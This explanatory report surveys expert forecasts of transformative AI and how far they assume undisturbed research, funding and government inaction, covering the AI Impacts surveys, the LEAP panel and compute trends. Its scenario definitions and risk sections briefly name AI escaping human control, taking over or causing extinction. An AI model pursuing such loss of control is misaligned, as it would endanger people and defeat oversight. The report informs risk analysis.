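# Expert Forecasts of Transformative AI, and How Much They Depend on Business as Usual in Government and Research

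## What is being forecast, and what "business as usual" assumes

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, such as doing nearly all the work that people do. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Forecasters today survey AI researchers, pool predictions from the public, or extend trends in computing power and test results. Careful forecasters give a probability for each date, because a single year doesn't show how unsure they are.

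Most of these forecasts apply only if governments leave AI development alone, money keeps flowing into it, and no war or collapse interrupts research. Some forecasters state these conditions, while others leave them implicit. To work out how much a date depends on them, a reader needs to know which event the date is for and exactly what the conditions cover.

### Three kinds of scenario

Forecasters forecast when three kinds of events will happen: machines matching people at nearly all work, AI running AI research and soon surpassing the people who built it, and AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe.

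The usual label for the first group is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed test. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the policy research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also list seven other definitions, including matching a well-educated adult across the core areas of human cognition and automating scientific research from hypothesis to experiment.

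Surveys use terms that sound stricter, but their definitions also vary. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier poll by Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), used the same label for a much less demanding standard, a machine that matches an ordinary person in most occupations. Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median dates for HLMI and FAOL were about 70 years apart, even though the two seem nearly the same, since an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. Even specialists misread the definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe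 FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, whereas the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents may have misread the question the same way.

The second group concerns AI research itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company has a SAR when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. A SAR need not be good at other work, such as law. TED-AI, a milestone between the SAR and superintelligence, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project defines as a gap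 between the AI and the best humans twice as large as the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Superintelligence follows the SAR within months in some of the project's simulations, but in others progress stalls until more computing power is available, so a forecast date for one milestone can't be used as a date for the other.

Catastrophe is harder to define with a test. In the newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes among the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change the outcome), a visible AI takeover, and the death of everyone. The research group Epoch AI does set numerical thresholds in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), an essay about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. It dates the arrival of transformative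 AI to the first year when world output or energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30%, or when fewer than one billion people remain alive. An economic boom and the death of most of humanity both satisfy this definition, so a forecast date alone doesn't show which to expect. Catastrophe also doesn't have to come last in the sequence. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems well short of AGI could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology.

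Two people can therefore agree on all the evidence and still name different years. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it begins to change productivity or the labor market. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The lag could be much shorter for software, which companies can distribute almost instantly. Differences in definition also don't explain all the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training often disagree even when they look at the same data.

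### Compute, software and time horizons

Many forecasters base their dates on a few measured quantities. The most basic is compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. A thousand chips running for 100 days supply twice the compute of the same chips running for 50 days.

Software efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute yields. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than its older GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although both took the same amount of training compute. Better algorithms explain part of such gains, and better training data may explain more.

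Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute while its software becomes three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold. Software efficiency is much harder to estimate than physical compute. The Epoch AI piece guesses that it improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold, and says the guess might change from one day to the next. The gain from better software can also depend on how much compute is used. In one set of experiments that the piece describes, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design to reach the same result in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. If much software progress works like this, limiting the growth of compute would also slow software progress.

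A fourth measure, the time horizon, describes what a model can do. It is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given success rate. METR, the evaluation group that devised the measure, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it had even odds of success on a software task that takes a skilled person that long. The horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long the AI works, and the AI is typically several times faster than the person on tasks it completes. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained, come mostly from software and related fields, and have clear criteria for success.

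*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and forecasters often extrapolate this trend because it has been so regular. However, METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead add in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

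### What business as usual assumes

"Business as usual" bundles together three assumptions that can fail separately.

One assumption is that governments neither restrict AI nor take control of it. A legal cap on the size of training runs would break this assumption, and so, in effect, would a pause agreed among companies, because both are deliberate choices to hold AI back. Lifland and colleagues make their dates conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Government intervention could also speed AI up, since a state that took over the leading companies might spend more on them than investors would.

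Another assumption is that funding and compute keep growing. A credit squeeze or a shortage of chips or electricity could end that growth even if no official decided to slow AI.

The last assumption is that war or collapse won't disrupt science. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They included this instruction only before the HLMI questions, so the FAOL answers are not conditional on it. The wording also does not specify whether a law against large training runs would count as a disruption.

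Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment, scaling and improvement continue on their present course, and they list what might end it: a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. All of these except the plateau would be ways for business as usual to end. Present methods could stop working even if governments did nothing and investors kept funding them, so a business-as-usual forecast should already account for that risk.

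The second assumption requires a trend to continue, which is more demanding than requiring a level to hold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, while the cost of training grows 3.5-fold and the performance per dollar of chips grows 1.49-fold. Multiplying the last two figures gives 5.2, so together they account for about all of the growth in compute, and most of it comes from higher spending.

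If spending stayed at today's level, training compute would grow only through improvements in chips, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of about 17 months. Anthropic's accounts show how steeply spending has been rising. The company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If it kept spending at that quarterly rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year and still fall below the trend.

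*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how such a slowdown would affect capability growth. In its model, halving compute growth also halves the growth of time horizons, so a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. This result assumes that compute is what limits research, which rules out a surge driven by AI researchers improving their own software.

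### From a conditional forecast to an overall one

A forecast that assumes business as usual is a conditional forecast: it gives the chance of a milestone in one kind of world. To get the overall chance, a forecaster lists the possible worlds so that they do not overlap and nothing is left out, multiplies the probability of each world by the chance of the milestone in that world, and adds up the results:

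$$P(M) = \sum_i P(W_i)\,P(M \mid W_i)$$

Here $M$ is the milestone arriving by a given date and $W_i$ is one of the worlds.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that nothing disrupts AI development before 2030, and a 60% chance of the milestone by then if nothing does. The other 30% goes to a slowdown, in which the chance of the milestone is 15%. The overall chance is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.42 + 0.045, or 46.5%. Quoting the 60% as the overall chance would overstate the forecast by 13.5 percentage points and make the milestone seem more likely than not.

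The size of the error is the probability of a slowdown times the difference it makes, here 0.30 × 0.45. If the chance of a slowdown were only 5%, the overall figure would be about 58%, and assuming business as usual would hardly matter. If the chance were still 30% but a slowdown made the milestone impossible before 2030, the overall figure would be 42%. The possibility that governments might intervene is therefore little reason to change a forecast without estimates of how likely intervention is and how much it would lower the chance of reaching the milestone.

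Both numbers are hard to obtain, and whether business as usual continues depends partly on the pace of progress, because fast progress may provoke a government into acting. In the same post that gives their dates, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so their conditional forecast describes a future they are trying to prevent. The timing of a restriction also matters, since one that arrives after the milestone cannot delay it.

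Epoch AI's 2023 essay gives forecasts both with and without the business-as-usual assumption. Its author thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years, assuming no coordinated delay, substantial regulation, great-power war or comparable catastrophe, or global depression. After accounting for all potential delays, the author's median was about 20 years, with a 22% chance that transformative AI would not arrive before 2100. Part of the five-year difference reflects the author's doubts about the model itself, so it doesn't show how much delay politics and war alone might add.

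An overall probability also leaves out what kind of future the delay produces. A recession might leave the same companies building the same systems a few years later, with the same dangers. A government that seized those companies could move the date by less and still change who controls the technology and what they use it for. Each possible break with business as usual therefore raises the questions of how far it would move the date and whether it would change the kind of danger.

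## Surveys of AI researchers that assume science continues undisturbed

Some pollsters ask respondents to assume business as usual. The largest example is a series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sent to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Before respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI Impacts asked them to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces this instruction.

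The same words appear in Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. A 2011 poll by Sandberg and Bostrom used a narrower condition, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress".

### What the instruction excludes

The 2011 wording excludes only a catastrophe that stops progress. The later wording plausibly also excludes a major war or a long collapse in research funding, even if some laboratories stay open.

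It is less clear how the instruction applies to regulation. A ban on large training runs would leave most human scientific activity untouched, so a respondent who read the instruction literally and expected a ban should have given a later date. Another respondent might have taken the instruction to be about AI research, ignored the ban and given an earlier date. Both would have followed the instruction, and their answers don't show which reading they chose. Laws against building AI might have affected the dates, but laws against using it in particular jobs should not have, because the question was about feasibility rather than adoption.

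Every version of the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed, so there is no comparison group for measuring its effect on the forecasts. The nearest evidence comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which asked about the previous decade. The median respondent estimated that AI would have progressed 35% less with half as much funding, 25% less with half as much researcher effort, and 60% less if the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20.

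Respondents in 2022 expected to wait about 37 years for an even chance of HLMI. Assuming steady progress, a lasting funding cut that slowed it by 35% would lengthen the wait to 57 years, moving the date from about 2060 to about 2079. Applying the hardware answer in the same way gives a wait of more than 90 years. These projections are rough, since respondents did not make them and steady progress is a crude assumption, but the answers suggest that many respondents thought the dates depended heavily on funding and hardware.

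### Who answered, and how the answers become one date

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Of those invited, 170 (31%) replied. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The mean date for an even chance was 2081, because some people gave dates very far in the future. The medians and means exclude answers of "never", which 17% of respondents gave for the 90% date.

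AI Impacts instead invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023 it widened the pool to six venues and offered each participant $50. It reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Each person saw only some of the questions, so the 2023 survey's date for HLMI is based on 1,714 answers and its date for full automation of labor (FAOL) on 774.

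The surveys asked for dates in two ways. Half the respondents got fixed probabilities and said how many years would pass before HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half got fixed years and gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points and then averaged the curves:

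$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ assigns to the milestone arriving by year $t$, and $n$ is the number of respondents. The published date is the year when the average, $\bar F(t)$, reaches 50%.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often misses one of the three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, refitted the 2023 answers with curves that pass through all three and found that the combined result hardly changed. Averaging people's forecasts affects the result more. Suppose one person is certain that a milestone will arrive by 2035 and another is certain that it won't arrive before 2150. Their average is 50% for the 115 years in between, and a slight change in either opinion could move the published date by decades.

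### The dates, and the 69-year gap

Grace and colleagues report these years for a 50% chance:

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and the summer of 2022, then moved 13 years earlier by October 2023. The date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027 between those last two surveys. The release of ChatGPT between them is a likely reason for the shift, although the surveys did not test this. Nearer-term forecasts had been moving later. Respondents in the later rounds expected 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey to take longer than the 2016 respondents had.

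AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its founder, Katja Grace, still described the results as "coming soon" in an *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The dates from the 2023 survey are what researchers predicted three years ago, before most of the progress that forecasters now argue about.

The 69-year gap between forecasts for two nearly identical milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a single date. When the survey fixed the number of years and asked for a probability, the median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance, according to Adamczewski.

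One possible explanation for the gap is that the instruction to assume undisturbed science came only before the HLMI questions, so people answering about FAOL may have allowed for wars and bans. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published method, FAOL has a 20% chance by 2051, while HLMI has more than a 50% chance by then. For disruption alone to produce that difference, respondents would have to expect at least a 60% chance of something that prevents full automation before 2051. If disruption only delayed full automation, that chance would have to be even higher.

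The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

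Part of its size comes from averaging the forecasts. Adamczewski found that the probabilities researchers gave for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and by 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. The average therefore climbs slowly in his reconstruction, from 20% in 2051 to 50% around 2110, or about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, a five-point difference in the average probability moves the 50% date by about a decade.

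A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Respondents given fixed probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those given fixed years. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift still seems real, because even 34 years is less than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, and the drop was statistically significant among respondents given fixed probabilities.

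Adamczewski pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and takes the median respondent at each date. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. He is unsure that the median is the best way to combine the answers, but pooling does include the FAOL answers, which papers citing the survey tend to omit. Of seven papers he found that cited either date, six gave only HLMI, the earlier one, and none gave only FAOL.

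### How the choice of respondents moves the date

When response rates are low, the people who replied may be those with strong views about AI. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) doubted the results because researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened the survey.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), political scientists who study how people reason about the history of technology, make a similar objection to the earlier polls. They argue that anyone willing to answer a poll about the date of AGI probably already thinks AGI is a meaningful topic. They also note that about 68% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. They say such polls can make an older faith in ever-accelerating technology look scientifically supported.

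Müller and Bostrom's figures partly support this. Participants in the AGI conference, who sent 72 of the 170 replies, gave a median date of 2040, against 2050 for the most-cited authors. The other conference that the pollsters had organized attracted many critics of AI, and its participants gave 2048. The enthusiasts seem to have pulled the overall date forward by up to ten years, which is a smaller bias than the one that comes from swapping "tasks" for "occupations".

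The AI Impacts surveys are less exposed to self-selection by people already interested in AI timelines. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" before about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Grace and colleagues also compared public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Researchers based in Asia were somewhat underrepresented, and respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

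These checks can't detect differences of opinion unrelated to location, seniority or employer. They also don't address Fisher and Severini's broader argument that disagreements about AGI come largely from beliefs about how technology develops over long periods, a subject on which computer scientists have no special authority. Grace and colleagues concede much of this by describing their respondents as experts in AI rather than in forecasting.

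In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk polled the attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033, and only 27% gave a date after 2035. That median is 14 years earlier than the AI Impacts survey's 2047, but the gap reflects three differences between the surveys. The attendees had mostly chosen their careers because they took the danger seriously, so early dates are unsurprising. They also answered more than two years after the AI Impacts respondents, and they considered an easier milestone, the ability to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The organizers did not tell them to assume that science would continue undisturbed, which should, if anything, have made their dates later.

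Forecasters who follow AI closely also give early dates. Participants in a forecasting exercise described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median date of 2030 for machines better than people at every cognitive task, a definition that leaves out physical work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted 2025 events about equally well, so the record so far doesn't show whether to trust early dates over late ones.

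Academic researchers have been more doubtful about present methods. In a 2025 survey published by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method and gave no date, so the result doesn't contradict a forecast of 2047. But it makes the assumption of undisturbed science more important, because if AGI needs new ideas, its date depends on researchers having the freedom and funding to find them.

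Sarma and colleagues describe a pattern that suggests another reason for caution, though the evidence for it is thin. Forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The HLMI forecast from 2023, 24 years away, fits this pattern, but the 2022 forecast of 37 years doesn't. Müller and Bostrom recount a poll at a 2006 conference that doesn't fit either. In that poll, 41% of those voting thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen.

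### The nearer milestones in December 2026

The surveys also asked about specific tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2023, respondents gave at least an even chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Software agents now take on far larger jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days.

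Respondents' forecasts for mathematics were much too late. They expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, which puts the mathematical milestone after 2043. In December 2026, the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that an internal Anthropic model had found a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, settling a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades.

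AI is further behind in machine learning research. One survey milestone was for AI to take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents had done all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

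So the 2023 respondents misjudged the order of events as well as their speed. Their error about mathematics is a reason to suspect that 2047 is too late a date for HLMI. But HLMI requires machines to do every task, including wiring a house, and success in mathematics is weak evidence that they can do physical work. The forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 will be hard to judge, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

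### The risks that respondents saw

In its questions about danger, AI Impacts instead asked respondents to suppose that HLMI would exist "at some point", without giving a date or describing what governments had done beforehand. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that HLMI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty.

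Wording also affected these answers. The median probability was 5% for AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but 10% for this happening through a failure to control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no one gave contradictory answers, but the result shows that respondents held these numbers loosely. Participation bias is a less likely problem, because AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

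Only one question came close to addressing whether a slower pace would be safer. Respondents chose the rate of progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. The survey did not ask how much the chance of a catastrophe would change at each speed.

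## An expert panel's dates for AGI and its risk estimates for slow and fast progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate those predictions are, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when they expect AGI and how the chance of a catastrophe depends on the pace of AI progress. Unlike AI Impacts, the institute did not tell respondents to assume undisturbed science when answering its AGI question, so a panelist who expected a ban, a war or a funding collapse should have given a later date.

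### The panel and its comparison groups

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The researchers recruited them using lists of highly cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models, economists who study technology, and staff at policy institutions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

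About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They earned that record mainly on geopolitical questions. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population.

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to send a new survey, which it calls a wave, every month for at least three years. It repeats some questions to see whether panelists change their minds. Panelists explain their answers in writing. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

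Part of the panelists' pay depends on accuracy. Under a simple rule of the kind the institute uses, a forecaster who gives an event probability $p$ receives a penalty of $(p-x)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% minimizes their expected penalty by answering 30%, so they have no incentive to exaggerate. The rule gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate about events decades away, so Murphy and colleagues plan to identify the panelists who are most accurate about the near future and then look at their long-run forecasts.

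Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the institute's industry list and 96 of the 881 on its policy list completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the known characteristics of the people they had first set out to recruit, and their main findings held. But reweighting can't correct for opinions that made some people keener to join. The mix of professions seems to matter little. When the institute compared the four kinds of expert across its questions, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the roughly 20 expected by chance.

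### AGI by 2050, if it comes this century

The panel gave its AGI dates in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

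The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, rather than 50%. By the same calculation, the chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it passes 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

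AI Impacts' respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2047, a decade earlier than the LEAP experts' date, although HLMI looks harder to reach because it includes physical work. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years later, after a period of fast progress. Some of them may have allowed for regulation or war, but a single date without conditions doesn't show how much that changed their forecasts.

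The date also depends on what panelists would call AGI. If AI passed both tests but half the panel still disputed that it was AGI, the milestone would not have been reached. A vote in 2050 would also require the panel to still exist, and the institute has planned for only a few years.

Wave 8 repeated one question from the first wave, about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. Panelists answered on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. After nine months of rapid progress, about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

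### Forecasts that AI overtook

The panel's short-term forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In Wave 8, the institute asked for the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The best at that point was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and was about 20 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

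The median expert also gave even odds that a model would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the 80% horizon grows at the seven-month pace that METR found for the 50% horizon, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027, before all three dates.

The forecasts in Wave 4, at the end of 2025, had also been too low. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment on that post that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers.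 The score is therefore noisy, but it still matched the median forecast for 2030 within weeks.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert had also given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems, chosen in 2000, by the time of that forecast. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved another in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that top forecasters asked that summer had given this a 5% chance of happening in 2026.

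Todd is a LEAP panelist and argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some stake in showing that others were too cautious. But he also lists his own errors, including a forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He finds that forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

This record makes 2050 look late for AGI. It is hard to judge how late, because the worst forecasting errors were on tests with clear right answers, while the AGI definition covers every office occupation, including many where the work is hard to check.

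### The dispute over the 23% figure

In the first wave, the institute's panelists read descriptions of AI in 2030 after slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is a useful assistant, while in the rapid one it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cancer cures. In the institute's best-known early result, Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

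The institute had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits Yarrow Bouchard with catching the mistake and separates three questions that had been confused. The paper's main text presented the results as the likelihood of rapid progress, a footnote described the question as how likely the panel was to choose the rapid scenario, and panelists had actually estimated what share of the panel would choose it.

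The difference is large enough to matter. Let $p$ be a forecaster's own probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and $b$ the share who would choose it anyway if progress were not. The forecaster's best answer to the question that the institute asked is

$$s = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

An answer of 23% is therefore consistent with many different beliefs about the chance of rapid progress. With $a$ at 90% and $b$ at 10%, it implies a 16% chance. If $b$ is 20% instead, the implied chance falls to 4%. If a forecaster expected a hesitant panel, with $a$ at 60% and $b$ at 5%, the same answer would imply a 33% chance. Many panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The descriptions of the scenarios ran to more than three pages, and one panelist, the superforecaster David Mathers, said he had misread the question.

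The institute corrected its paper and its launch post, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, added that the paper's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts both points and suggests asking for both the plain probability and a forecast that the institute can score. That would have been better, since most readers wanted to know the plain probability.

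Bouchard also objects that the slow scenario is ambitious. In it, household robots can load a dishwasher and make coffee in some modern homes by 2030. A panelist who treats that as the least progress to expect may give higher answers than one who is shown no scenario. Correcting the report's wording doesn't remove this effect.

Good Judgment, the company that recruits superforecasters, has made a related complaint about Wave 5, which covered when AI would beat superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's blog post lost the nuance of the full report.

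### Catastrophe and crime in slow and rapid worlds

In Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked panelists to estimate the risk of harm under a slow scenario and a rapid one. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid scenario it can by then match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a global catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI will directly cause such a catastrophe. The middle column, for which panelists assumed nothing about the pace of AI progress, comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

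| By the end of | Slow progress | Any pace | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The risk by 2050 and by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. The risk by 2030 is about twelve times as high, though people are poor at telling 0.08% from 0.3%. The median expert also attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with about 30% in the slow one.

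Panelists considered smaller disasters much more likely. In a forecast that assumed no particular pace of AI progress, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Panelists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.
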